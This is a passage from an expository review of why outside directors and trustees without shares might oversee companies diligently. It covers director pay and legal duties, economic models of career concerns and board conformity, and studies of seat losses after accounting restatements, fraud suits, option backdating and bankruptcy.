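# Reputation, liability and career concerns as incentives for directors without equity

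## Outside directors, their pay and their legal duties

A board of directors has final authority over a company. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the managers. Most directors of large US companies are outside directors, meaning they are not executives or employees of the company. They serve part-time, alongside another career or after retiring from one. Most of their pay comes in company shares, on the theory that people who own stock will look after its value.

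Some directors hold no shares, including those at nonprofits, which have none to give. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, an artificial intelligence (AI) company, elect a majority of its board, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls Anthropic's rival OpenAI. People in such positions don't gain or lose money when a share price changes. If they do the job well, they have other motives, and researchers have mainly studied two possibilities, concern for their reputations and the threat of lawsuits.

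### What a board does and who sits on it

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law supplies the usual rules for boards. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board either manages the company itself or directs the people who do. Boards of large companies do the latter. Each year, the recruiting firm Spencer Stuart studies the boards of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies. Spencer Stuart (2025) describes a board's job as overseeing and advising management, guiding long-term strategy, planning for the next chief executive, and seeing that the company handles its risks and obeys the law.

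The average S&P 500 board had 10.7 members in 2025, and 86% of directors were independent. "Independent" is a stricter label than "outside" because an independent director also has no important business or family tie to the company. On about two-thirds of these boards, the chief executive was the only member who was not independent. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) summarize the usual argument for independent directors, which is that they make better monitors because they can look at a chief executive's proposals fairly dispassionately.

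Stockholders elect directors at the annual meeting. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director with or without cause, though they usually need cause if directors serve staggered terms. But elections seldom offer stockholders a choice. Bebchuk and Fried pointed out in 2003 that management's list of candidates was typically the only one, so anyone who wanted a board seat needed a place on that list. Chief executives had a good deal of influence over who was on it.

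Independent directors now chair the committees that nominate candidates. By Spencer Stuart's count, 88% of S&P 500 boards also use majority voting, up from 56% seventeen years earlier. Under majority voting, even an unopposed candidate can fail to win enough votes. Seats still open slowly, with new directors making up only 7% of all directors in 2025. Spencer Stuart (2026) counted 364 new independent directors the following year, the fewest in a decade.

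In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors of US public companies, 81% rated a candidate's fit with the board's culture as very important, while only 27% said the same of specialized expertise in subjects such as AI or cybersecurity. The power to renominate has partly shifted from the chief executive to fellow directors, but a director who wants to keep the seat still has to please colleagues.

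### Little time and second-hand information

An outside directorship is a small part-time job. S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in 2025, and half of them met six times or fewer. Spencer Stuart (2024) put the average workload for directors of public companies at 242 hours a year, while Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, gave a figure of more than 300, up from less than 250 a decade earlier. Even the higher figure comes to about six hours a week. Sikora, of the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), adds that the hours cannot grow indefinitely, because a director who spends too much time at the company starts to look less independent of it.

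Directors of large companies receive hundreds of pages of dense reading before a meeting, according to *Board Overload* by Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026), who interviewed board members and collected data on their meetings. They argue that overloaded directors rely on mental shortcuts and put less effort into learning about unfamiliar subjects. They also think boards are limited more by the time they have to deliberate together than by the time each director has to prepare, since even a very diligent director cannot add an hour to a full agenda.

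Some boards have done far less than this. In an extreme case, board meetings at the carmaker Nissan under Carlos Ghosn lasted 19 minutes on average, according to a special committee's investigation cited in Davis (2019), *Closing the Information Gap*.

A more ordinary problem is that directors get almost everything they know about the company from the managers whose work they are supposed to check. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, in *Board 3.0* (2019), describe the resulting director as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated", and note that boards rely heavily on the share price to judge management's performance. Delaware law fully protects directors from liability for relying in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Directors who answered the survey behind NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) wanted better risk reports that look ahead to emerging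 trends.

### How companies pay outside directors

Under the Delaware Code, the board sets its own members' pay unless the company's charter or bylaws provide otherwise. The average outside director of an S&P 500 company received $336,352, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation* (2025). That is more than $1,000 an hour for 242 to 300 hours of work, though the surveys of hours and the pay figure cover different people.

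Outside directors receive most of their pay in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, whose value rises and falls with the company's. Stock awards made up 59% of average director pay at S&P 500 companies, stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) 3%, and cash 36%. Technology companies had the highest proportion in stock awards, at 67%. *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles* (Vnuk, White and Jean-Louis) gives newer figures for the 100 largest US public companies, from filings made in 2026. Median pay was $342,000, with an average split of 65% equity and 35% cash.

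Directors' cash pay is nearly always a flat annual fee. Only 2% of S&P 500 boards still pay directors for each meeting they attend, down from 62% in 2005. Equity is therefore the only large part of their pay that depends on the company's performance.

Companies also want directors to keep the shares. Of the 100 companies that Vnuk and colleagues studied, 91% set a minimum holding for outside directors, most often five times the annual cash fee, with five years to reach it. At the sample's typical pay, that minimum would be roughly $600,000, and a director holding that much stock would lose about $60,000 on paper if the price fell by 10%.

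This arrangement is fairly recent. According to Elson (1997), in *Director Compensation and the Management-Captured Board*, directors were once major shareholders who served without pay, and early American legal doctrine gave them no right to pay. As companies grew and their shares spread among many small holders, managers began choosing the directors, and often chose people who owned little or no stock. Companies then began to pay directors in cash, a practice that was becoming common by the mid-1950s. By the 1980s many companies were paying $40,000 a year or more, plus other benefits.

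Elson thought this had made boards passive, because a director who owed a well-paid and prestigious seat to management had little personal reason to challenge management. He proposed paying outside directors mainly in shares they could not sell while in office, and abolishing the other forms of pay.

Angry investors also pushed companies to pay directors in stock in the 1990s. At Archer-Daniels-Midland, a food-processing company then under federal antitrust investigation, large shareholders withheld their votes from the board in 1995. A committee of directors then recommended paying board members half in stock and ending their pensions. The shift toward stock continued in later decades. Among the 100 largest companies, equity rose from 58% of standard director pay in the 2015 edition of the study by Vnuk and colleagues to 65% in 2026.

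Elson's complaint implies that even a flat fee creates an incentive for directors without equity. The fee does not change with the company's results, but it stops if the director loses the seat, so a director who needs the money has a reason to please whoever controls the next nomination.

### Directors and trustees who hold no stock

Delaware law does not require directors to own shares. The Delaware Code lets each company set its own qualifications for directors, including share ownership, in its charter or bylaws. Three kinds of overseers commonly own no shares.

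Directors of nonprofits have no shares to own, because a nonprofit has no stockholders. Many of them serve without pay.

Trustees hold property for the benefit of others or for a stated purpose. When the property is a company's shares, the trustees can vote them, but any gain in value belongs to the trust. Voting the shares can give trustees a great deal of power, because a Delaware charter may let the holders of one class of shares elect particular directors, and a trust can hold that class. Anthropic's trustees get their authority over its board this way.

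The remaining group is directors of ordinary companies who are not allowed to own the company's stock. The ban may come from the company's charter, the director's main employer or a conflict-of-interest policy.

All three lack a link that the standard design has. In explaining why it set up its trust, Anthropic lists the usual ways directors answer to stockholders: stockholders elect and remove them, can sue them, and often ensure that they are paid in shares. Each of these pushes directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. Taking away the shares weakens that push but does not by itself push directors toward anything else, such as public safety.

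### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe the company and its stockholders two main legal duties, whether or not they own stock.

Under the duty of care, directors must inform themselves before they decide. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, judges consider how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it, and whether they took expert advice. Judges find a breach only for gross negligence, which means a drastic departure from what a careful person in that position would do. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Lori Will writes that the duty "is not about results; it is about process". Will is a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about directors' duties.

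Under the duty of loyalty, directors must act in good faith for the company and its stockholders and must not use their position for personal gain. A director may not, for example, steer the company into an unfair deal with a business that the director owns. The duty also forbids directors to let the company break the law for profit, and it requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them.

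Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors met these duties. If most of the board had no conflicting interest, and the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. If most of the board had a conflict, the presumption may no longer apply, and the directors may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company.

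Will gives two reasons for this deference. Judges have no training in business and would be judging with hindsight. And if directors faced a lawsuit every time a risk turned out badly, they would stop taking risks, which would leave stockholders worse off.

Once a board has studied a risk, the rule protects its decision from second-guessing, whether it goes ahead or waits. But directors of an ordinary Delaware company must aim for long-term value for stockholders, and Will is explicit that they may serve other interests only as a means to that end. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that Anthropic uses, directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects.

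### Four motives and a hard case

Suppose an outside director receives a flat $150,000 a year and owns no shares. Management wants to launch a product that should be very profitable. The company's safety staff think there is a 2% chance that it will do serious harm, and they ask the board to delay it for six months of further tests. Everyone will see that the delay loses sales, gives a rival a head start and irritates the chief executive. If the tests find nothing, the director will have nothing to show for supporting them. Launching now will look like the right decision 98 times in 100. The director's fee is the same in every case. What would make this director study the safety staff's argument closely, and vote for delay if it is sound?

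One possible motive is money tied to results, but this director has no equity to provide it. Equity would not necessarily help here, since the share price might well fall on news of a delay.

Reputation is another incentive for directors without equity. Other people judge a director's ability by what happens at the company, and offer or withhold future board seats accordingly. Economists call this incentive "career concerns". How it affects a director's vote depends on what outsiders can see and who is hiring. A nominating committee that wants a watchful director and a chief executive who wants an agreeable one may draw opposite conclusions from the same vote for delay.

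Fear of liability can also motivate outside directors. Stockholders can sue directors who neglect their duties, but the business judgment rule protects most decisions. For the rest, charter clauses, company promises to pay directors' costs, and insurance spare directors most of the expense. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) report in *Outside Director Liability* that outside directors have rarely had to pay anything themselves. They argue that this is reasonable, at least in countries where reputation and other pressures outside the law give directors enough reason to be vigilant.

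The last motive is personal commitment to the task. A director may care about the company's purpose or about the people whom the product could hurt, or may dislike doing a job badly. This motive does not depend on anyone finding out how the director voted, which is a considerable advantage in the case of the delayed product. But it is the hardest of the four to measure, and a company cannot create it by contract. Whoever appoints the director has to look for it beforehand, with little evidence except how the candidate has behaved in other jobs.

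## How reputation could motivate a director, in theory

Eugene Fama's *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980) made the classic case that a labor market can discipline people who own little of the company they run. Fama pointed out that stockholders spread their money over many companies, so they have little reason to watch any one of them closely. A manager has more at stake, because future employers will look at how the last company did. Top managers therefore have reason to monitor one another, though they might also collude at the stockholders' expense. Fama thought outside directors made collusion less likely. He described them as "professional referees" who oversee the competition among top managers, and he expected the market for directors to pay them according to how well they did this.

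Fama called the later adjustment of a person's pay "ex post settling up". It fully removes the incentive to shirk only if the person's future earnings fall by at least as much as everyone else lost from the shirking. He thought this could happen, and that the penalty could even exceed that loss. For example, a young economist who publishes a bad article may lose more in reputation than the publisher loses in sales.

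Outside directors of large companies have far less to lose from poor oversight than the stockholders do as a group. If poor oversight cuts the value of a $50 billion company by 1%, stockholders lose $500 million. A director who lost three board seats for ten years, at the average S&P 500 fee of about $336,000 a year, would lose about $10 million. That gives the director good reason to read the board papers, but it does not make the director weigh the company's losses as an owner would.

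In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) wrote that managers propose and carry out decisions, while the board approves them and monitors the results. Most outside directors hold senior jobs elsewhere, and their earning power depends mainly on those jobs. A board seat lets them show that they are good at judging other people's decisions. Fama and Jensen argued that this signal is credible when directors are paid little and would lose much of their standing if the board failed so badly that an outsider took over the company. They offered this as a hypothesis and gave no evidence on what happened to directors' careers. By their logic, today's fees of more than $1,000 an hour weaken the signal, since a director may simply want the money.

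For nonprofit overseers, who hold no shares, Fama and Jensen relied more on evidence of commitment than on the hope of another post. Nonprofit boards face no threat of takeover, because nobody can buy control through shares. Fama and Jensen observed that these boards include few managers, often choose their own successors, and consist mostly of substantial donors who serve without pay. By continuing to give money or time, board members assure other donors that they take the job seriously.

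### Holmstrom's model of career concerns

Fama did not explicitly model how a director or manager chooses effort. Holmstrom did in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), first written in 1982. His model concerns a manager, but it applies equally well to an outside director on a flat fee.

Each year produces an outcome that outsiders can see:

outcome = ability + effort + luck

Nobody knows the director's ability, including the director, and everyone starts with the same estimate of it and the same uncertainty. Outsiders cannot see effort or luck separately. The company pays the director in advance, so this year's fee does not depend on this year's work, and a director with only one year to serve would have no reason to make an effort. But next year's pay depends on how able the director seems by then.

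Observers can work out how much effort to expect from someone in the director's position. They subtract it from the outcome, which leaves ability plus luck, and they must decide how much of any surprise to credit to ability. This depends on precision, which is one divided by the variance (a standard measure of spread). A precise belief is one that people hold with little uncertainty, and a precise outcome is one that luck affects little. The rule for updating is:

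weight on the outcome = precision of the outcome ÷ (precision of the outcome + precision of the prior belief)

Suppose observers rate a director's ability at 10, with a precision of 1, and the outcome has a precision of 0.25. They give the outcome a weight of 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.2. If they expect an effort of 3, they expect an outcome of 13. If the outcome is 15, 2 more than expected, they raise the director's rating by 0.2 × 2, to 10.4, and attribute the remaining 1.6 to luck.

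The director can take advantage of this. One more unit of effort raises the outcome by one, and observers who cannot see the extra effort raise the rating by 0.2. The gain shrinks as later outcomes come in, to 0.17 the year after and 0.14 the year after that. Suppose each point of rating is worth $20,000 a year in future posts. The extra unit of effort then earns the director $4,000 next year, about $3,300 the year after, and so on. If the director counts money as worth 10% less for each year of waiting, ten years of these gains are worth about $15,100 today. The general formula is:

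value of one more unit of effort = v × [βp/(h + p) + β²p/(h + 2p) + β³p/(h + 3p) + …]

Here v is the yearly value of a point of rating ($20,000), β is the discount factor (0.9), h is the precision of the prior belief (1) and p is the precision of the outcome (0.25). The sum has one term for each year in which the director still wants posts. It incorporates a correction from Heinsalu (2018). *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* lists several mathematical errors in the original, including a sum that started a year too early. Correcting them left the results qualitatively the same.

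The director keeps adding effort until the time and trouble of doing more outweigh the added benefit. Effort therefore rises with the weight observers put on the outcome and with the value of future posts.

Observers expect a director to work hard to look able, and they allow for it, so on average the effort does not raise the director's rating. But a director who slacked off would look less able than before. Holmstrom compared the situation to a rat race.

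The incentive also weakens over time if ability never changes, because observers eventually learn what it is. After twelve outcomes, the precision of their belief has risen from 1 to 4, and the weight they give the next outcome has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.06. A director with a long record therefore has much less to gain or lose from one more year, and in the long run effort falls to zero.

Holmstrom avoided this by letting ability drift over time. If the drift adds as much uncertainty each year as the outcome removes, the weight stays at 0.2 permanently. He compared the resulting effort with the efficient level, which a manager would choose if he kept the full value of what he produced. For a manager who never retires, career concerns supply 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) of that incentive, or about 64%. They supply all of it only if the manager cares as much about distant income as about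 income today. Fama's conclusion holds in that case, but Holmstrom thought it generally required "quite restrictive conditions".

### Noise, retirement and shared outcomes

In the model, the incentive weakens quickly as luck has a larger effect on the outcome. If the typical size of luck doubles, the precision of the outcome falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, and the weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. Observers then attribute nearly all of a good or bad result to luck, so the director gains little by improving it.

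Retirement weakens the incentive because it removes the later years from the sum. A director who wants posts for only one more year gains $3,600 in today's money from the extra unit of effort, instead of $15,100, and a director in the final year gains nothing. Fama had noticed this too, and it matters for boards because many outside directors have already retired from their main careers.

Holmstrom's model has a single manager, but a typical large company has about ten directors. Suppose the outcome is the sum of ten directors' abilities and efforts, plus the same amount of luck as before. Someone rating one director is also unsure about the other nine, and this uncertainty has the same effect as extra luck. It raises the variance of the noise from 4 to 13, so the weight drops to 1 ÷ 14, or about 0.07. One director's extra effort also raises all ten ratings equally, so colleagues get nine-tenths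 of the reputational benefit. Waiting for more outcomes does not solve the problem, because observers can learn only how good the board is as a whole, not how much each director contributed.

| Situation | Rise in next year's rating from one more unit of effort | Value of that unit today |
|---|---|---|
| One director, ten years of posts ahead | 0.20 | $15,100 |
| One director, ten years ahead, luck twice as large | 0.06 | $5,800 |
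| One director, one year ahead | 0.20 | $3,600 |
| One of ten directors, ten years ahead | 0.07 | $3,500 |
| One of ten directors, one year ahead, luck twice as large | 0.04 | $700 |

The proportions are more informative than the dollar amounts, which depend on the assumed $20,000 and might be far higher for a director with several prestigious seats. A director close to retirement, on a board of ten, in a business where luck matters a lot, has less than a twentieth of the incentive in the first row.

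### Avoiding decisions that test ability

Career concerns also affect which decisions people make. Holmstrom considered a manager who can propose an investment or claim that there was nothing worth proposing. Suppose the manager has a 50% chance of being talented, and projects succeed 80% of the time under talented managers and 40% of the time under others. Observers would raise the probability that the manager is talented to 67% after a success and lower it to 25% after a failure. On average the probability stays at 50%, so the project adds risk to the manager's reputation with no expected gain, and a manager who dislikes risk would rather propose nothing.

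Such a manager also prefers projects that could fail for reasons outside anyone's control, because failure is then weak evidence about talent. The amount the project might make or lose matters to the company but plays no part in the manager's choice. Holmstrom suggested giving the manager some stake in the result, possibly through stock options, which gain value if the project goes well but limit the loss if it goes badly. A director without equity has no such stake to offset the preference for decisions that reveal little about talent.

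### A name for protecting shareholders or for going easy on managers

Holmstrom's observers all want an able manager, but the people who fill board seats may disagree about what they want in a director. *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2016) presents a model in which a director can become known either for protecting shareholders or for being easy on managers.

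The model has two companies. On each board, directors vote on whether to shift control from the manager to the shareholders, for example by separating the jobs of chief executive and chair. Directors differ in how much they favor shareholders, and outsiders cannot observe this directly. After the vote, either company may happen to lose a director. If shareholders control that company, they look for a replacement from a board that sided with shareholders, whereas a manager in control looks for one from a board that left its manager in control.

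A director who wants a second seat therefore has to guess whether shareholders or management will control the other company. The advantage of a shareholder-friendly reputation over a management-friendly one is the value of a seat, times the chance that a given director gets the opening, times the amount by which the probability of shareholder control at the other company exceeds that of management control. In an example from the paper's 2014 draft, Levit and Malenko use boards of nine and a 20% chance of a vacancy. If a seat is worth 50 (in units of the director's satisfaction), the first two terms multiply to 50 × 0.2 ÷ 9, or about 1.1. A shareholder-friendly reputation is then worth about 0.9 more than a management-friendly one if the other company has a 90% chance of being under shareholder control, and about 0.9 less if the chance is 10%.

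The directors of the other company make the same calculation. The more likely one board is to side with shareholders, the more directors on the other board gain by doing the same, and the reverse also holds. When a seat is worth 5, the example has one equilibrium (a stable pattern of choices), in which shareholders win control about 35% of the time. When a seat is worth 50, it has three equilibria. Shareholders usually win in two of them, and managers usually win in the third. Two countries with similar companies and laws could therefore end up with very different boards.

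Making directors care more about their reputations therefore strengthens whichever pattern already exists, so it does not reliably make them more watchful. Levit and Malenko find the same effect when boards that decide by simple majority get larger, and when outsiders can see how each director voted. Where managers choose the directors, publishing the votes would make directors more reluctant to oppose management.

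Even when the market rewards shareholder-friendly directors, directors may hand control to shareholders just to improve their own reputations, when the manager's expertise would have served the company better. And if nearly all directors side with shareholders in votes, no one can tell from the votes which directors really favor them.

The model includes only two companies, which is a considerable simplification. Levit and Malenko acknowledge that the effect fades as the number of companies grows very large, but they argue that the relevant market is fairly small because companies mostly recruit directors from their own industry or region. They also cite some studies in which vigilant directors gained board seats and others in which they lost them.

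### Why boards conform and hide disagreement

Directors also have to consider how they look compared with their colleagues. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investment decisions and ignore important information of their own. This can be sensible for the manager but wasteful for society.

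Good judges tend to agree, so outsiders can treat agreement among directors as a sign of ability. In a small example that uses the assumptions of *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007), a board has two directors, each with a 50% chance of being a good judge. Good judges always read the situation correctly, so two of them never disagree, while a poor judge's opinion is no better than a coin toss. Outsiders should raise the probability that each director is a good judge to 60% if they learn that the two formed the same opinion independently, and lower it to 33% if they learn that the two disagreed.

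Now suppose the directors speak in turn. The first favors launching a product, but the second privately thinks it is dangerous. If the second director says so, the disagreement will make both of them look worse. Going along avoids this, but the board loses the second opinion, which was the point of having two directors. Outsiders who expect the second director to go along also learn nothing from the agreement.

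Visser and Swank found that reputation can distort a decision even when nobody speaks first. In their model, members share their information simultaneously and then vote on a project that they would reject without further information. The public sees the decision but never finds out whether it was right. Suppose there are two members, and they should adopt the project only if both think it is good. Adoption then tells the public that they agreed, and each member's rating rises to 60%. Rejection could mean that they agreed or disagreed, so each rating falls to about 45%. Members who care enough about their ratings will sometimes adopt the project when only one of them thinks it is good.

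Reputation can also favor an unconventional choice. If a board normally launches products on schedule, and outsiders believe it would delay only when its members agreed there was a problem, a delay could make the directors look well informed. By Scharfstein and Stein's argument, however, reputation favors launching if the first director to speak wants to launch. The theory does not establish which effect is stronger on a real board.

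Once the decision is made, however, the members have an interest in hiding any split. In the 2005 version of their paper, Visser and Swank give the example of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Only 8% of its members' votes from 1966 to 1996 were dissents, although members disagreed more often in discussion. A former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve thought its governors should argue in meetings but "close ranks in public". Forcing such a committee to publish transcripts may not help much, because Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that its members will hold the real discussion beforehand, in private.

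Visser and Swank also find a benefit from having members with weak career concerns. If members report their information honestly, a unanimity rule gives the deciding vote to the member who cares least about reputation, who is the least willing to accept a bad project to look competent. This protection is weaker when members can distort their reports, because those who care most about reputation have a reason to exaggerate the project's merits before the vote.

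### What reputation needs in order to work

For reputation to motivate a director, outsiders must see an outcome that reveals something about the board's work. Often there is no such outcome, as in the earlier case of the product delayed for safety tests. A director's diligence in such a case may be valuable, but observers have almost nothing to judge it by.

For reputation to motivate directors, outsiders must also be able to trace outcomes to individual board members. Boards meet in private and have reasons to present a united front, so a director who raised the right objection usually shares the blame with those who dismissed it. A director can make a disagreement public by resigning. Since 2004, US securities rules have required a company to disclose within four business days that a director left over a disagreement. But the director loses the seat, and management-friendly companies may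 hold the resignation against the director when filling their own board seats.

Finally, the outcome has to arrive while the director still wants other posts. A decision that takes fifteen years to go wrong will have little effect on the career of someone who plans to retire in five.

Accounting fraud comes closer to meeting these conditions than most failures of oversight do. The company corrects its published accounts on a known date, often within a few years of the error, and its filings name the directors who sat on the audit committee.

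## Board seats lost after fraud, lawsuits and failure

Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied what happens to outside directors after a company issues a restatement, which is a correction of its published accounts. He started from a US government list of companies that announced restatements between 1997 and 2001, and was able to follow the boards of 409 of them for three years.

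The most important group is the 264 companies that lowered their reported earnings, which suggests that managers had been making results look better than they were. Their shares fell 13% on average over the two days around the announcement. Another 69 companies raised their reported earnings. The remaining 76 made technical restatements, such as to follow a new accounting ruling, and had not misreported anything. Srinivasan paired each of the 264 companies with one in the same industry that had not restated but whose shares had performed about as badly.

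| Group | Companies | Outside directors who left within three years | Seats per director on other boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered reported earnings | 264 | 48.1% | Fell from 1.28 to 0.97 |
| Matched companies, no restatement | 264 | 33.1% | Fell about half as much |
| Raised reported earnings | 69 | 27.8% | Fell from 1.35 to 1.29 (not significant) |
| Technical restatement | 76 | 18.6% | No significant change |

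Nearly half of the outside directors left within three years of a downward restatement, compared with about 14% in the three years before it. But a third of directors at the matched companies also left, so much of this turnover is probably associated with poor performance in general. The restatement itself accounts for at most the remaining 15 percentage points.

The results for other boards are closer to what Fama had in mind, since those boards had no part in the failure. The outside directors of a company that restated its earnings downward held about six other seats between them and lost 1.51 of them, or about 25%. Some of this loss was ordinary, since the outside directors of a matched company lost 0.75 of a seat. The difference is about three-quarters of a seat for a group of nearly five people, which is 0.16 of a seat each, or roughly one extra lost seat for every six directors.

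Members of the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, lost more seats than other directors. If a restatement covered six more quarters, the average director outside the committee lost another 0.18 of a seat on other boards, and the average committee member lost another 0.36. After severe restatements, committee members were also more likely than their colleagues to leave the restating company's own board. These differences are the study's best evidence that observers were judging oversight, since all the directors shared the company's bad results, and those results cannot explain why committee members lost more.

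Some directors might also have left because a new chief executive replaced the old board. Of the companies that restated their earnings downward, 56% changed chief executives, against 27% of the matched companies. To account for this, Srinivasan looked separately at 51 pairs in which both companies had a new chief executive. Directors of the restating companies still left more often (59% against 44%) and lost more than twice as many seats on other companies' boards.

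The study leaves out 187 companies that stopped publishing the necessary information because they merged or lost their stock exchange listing. Some of the worst failures are probably among them. The study also counts only seats at public companies, so it cannot show whether a restatement hurts someone's chances of joining a nonprofit board.

### Lawsuits alleging fraud

Studies of shareholder lawsuits have produced less consistent results. Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, examined companies facing class actions over alleged fraud. Outside directors left the sued company's board no more often than usual, but they lost a significant number of seats on other companies' boards. They lost more seats when the allegations were more severe and when they had more responsibility for detecting fraud.

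Helland (2006), in *Reputational Penalties and the Merits of Class-Action Securities Litigation*, found that directors of companies accused of fraud gained more board positions than they lost, however he counted them. They seemed to suffer only if the settlement was among the largest quarter or if the US Securities and Exchange Commission had brought its own case.

Both studies found the clearest penalties in the most serious cases, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. Helland's results led him to doubt that most private suits had merit. If he is right, other boards were sensible to ignore the weak suits, and they were distinguishing real failures from mere accusations when choosing directors. That would explain the lack of penalties, but not why accused directors gained seats.

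Investors who sue can also choose which directors to name. Brochet and Srinivasan (2014), in *Accountability of independent directors*, studied suits from 1996 to 2010. According to a summary of the same title by Traficanti (2014), their sample had 805 sued companies with 5,461 independent directors, plus an equal number of companies that had a similar risk of being sued but were not. Investors named about 11% of the independent directors as defendants, and were more likely to name audit committee members and directors who had sold shares during the period of the alleged fraud.

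Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors how to vote, gave more negative recommendations to directors whom investors had named in a lawsuit, and more shareholders voted against them in later elections. These directors were also more likely than their unnamed colleagues to leave the sued company. The lawsuit may not have caused all of this, because lawyers presumably named the directors who already looked most blameworthy, and shareholders might have turned against them anyway.

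Executives who sit on the board are much more likely than outside directors to lose board seats after accusations of accounting fraud. Hoi and Robin (2010), in *Labor market consequences of accounting fraud*, tracked both groups for three years after such accusations. Executives were more than twice as likely to lose their seat at the accused company and at least five times as likely to lose a seat at another company. That seems fair, since executives prepare the accounts and outside directors only review them. Because of this difference, figures for whole boards overstate the risk to outside directors.

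### Backdated stock options

Directors of companies that backdated stock options did not lose seats on other boards, although the fault was clear and the names were well known. Executives' stock options normally fix the purchase price at the market price on the day the company grants them. These companies pretended to have granted options on an earlier day when the price was low, which made the options more valuable. The backdating came to light in 2006 and 2007, often a decade after it happened, and led to inquiries at about 270 companies.

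Ertimur, Ferri and Maber (2012), in *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay*, studied about 180 companies involved in stock option backdating. In board elections at these companies, shareholders withheld twice the share of votes that shareholders withheld elsewhere. They withheld the most from directors who had sat on the compensation committee, which sets executives' pay, during the backdating. So shareholders could work out who had been responsible years earlier.

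Compensation committee members also lost their seats more often. With other characteristics held at their averages, their chance of leaving by the second annual meeting after the news was 17.3%, compared with 12.7% for committee members at other companies. The chance rose to 29.4% if the company had to make a large restatement, and to 33.9% if it was also performing poorly. Audit committee members were no more likely to leave than their counterparts elsewhere.

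The same directors faced 346 elections at companies with no part in the scandal. Shareholders there withheld an average of 5.8% of votes from them, against 4.9% for other directors, but the gap disappeared once Ertimur and colleagues accounted for other differences. The directors also didn't lose more seats on other boards, even in the worst cases. RiskMetrics, which became the parent of Institutional Shareholder Services, never advised shareholders to oppose a director at one company because of backdating at another. Its officials said they thought doing so was unreasonable except in the most egregious cases.

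Two things may explain why false accounts hurt directors at other companies and backdating did not. Investigations found that many directors had not known they were approving backdated options, and perhaps could not have known. Backdating was also far more common than the number of inquiries suggests, so other boards may have had reason to be lenient. Ertimur and colleagues doubt that penalties confined to one company are large enough to make directors more careful when they approve executive pay.

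### Which boards drop a tainted director

Other companies have a financial reason to care about a director's record. When a company revised its past earnings downward, the stock prices of companies that shared a director with it fell an average of 0.24% relative to their industries, according to Srinivasan. The fall was 1.41% for companies whose own chief executive was the shared director. Kang (2008), in *Director interlocks and spillover effects of reputational penalties from financial reporting fraud*, found significant losses at 45 of 244 companies that shared directors with 30 companies accused of fraud. Losses were more likely if the shared director chaired an audit or governance committee.

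Some boards dismiss compromised directors more readily than others. Amanda Cowen and Jeremy Marcel studied 63 companies that had restated their accounts downward, and the other boards on which their directors sat. Fradera (2011) reports in *Why do some boards hang on to compromised directors?* that those boards dismissed the compromised directors from 28% of their other seats on average. Boards were most willing to dismiss them if many outside analysts and rating agencies followed the company. Boards with a moderate number of connections to other directors also acted more quickly than the best- and worst-connected boards, perhaps because their own standing was less settled.

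Fich and Shivdasani found that directors tied to fraud were more likely to lose seats at companies with stronger governance, and that those companies' shares rose when the directors left. Baum, Bohn and Chakraborty (2007) found in *Corporate Board Turnover and Securities Fraud Litigation* that the turnover of outside directors depended more on how a fraud suit ended at companies where institutions and other large investors held more of the shares.

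All of this fits Levit and Malenko's model, in which a shareholder-friendly reputation helps a director only where shareholders have power. A director who mostly sits on management-friendly boards, and expects to continue, has less to fear from a restatement.

Directors may also lose standing because of the people they serve with. Shakya (2023), in *Reputational Spillovers between Board Directors*, found that when a fraud suit at one company hurt a director's reputation, the damage spread to people who served on a committee with that director elsewhere. This gives directors a reason to choose their colleagues carefully, but those who lose standing this way could not have prevented it by working harder.

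### Bankruptcy

Bankruptcy is a more drastic failure than a restatement, but it is weaker evidence of a bad board, because a company can go bankrupt despite an excellent one. Srinivasan cites a 1990 study by Stuart Gilson, who found that 46% of directors remained after their company had reorganized in bankruptcy. Those who left held 33% fewer seats on other boards three years later.

The first figure is weak evidence about reputation, since creditors often take over a bankrupt company and want their own people on the board. The drop in other seats is stronger evidence, but it covers only the directors who left, who may well have had the worst records or the least interest in more board work.

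A later study suggests that bankruptcy does not necessarily make directors more cautious. *Director bankruptcy experience and corporate risk taking* examined companies with a director who had been through a bankruptcy at another company. In the years after the bankruptcy, these companies took on more financial risk. Their reliance on debt rose by 5.2% of the sample average relative to other companies, and they held 14.1% less cash. One possible reason is that the directors found bankruptcy less damaging than they had expected. But the study would tend to miss the directors whose careers suffered most, because directors can influence a second company only if they keep their seats there.

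### Proxy contests and the question of cause

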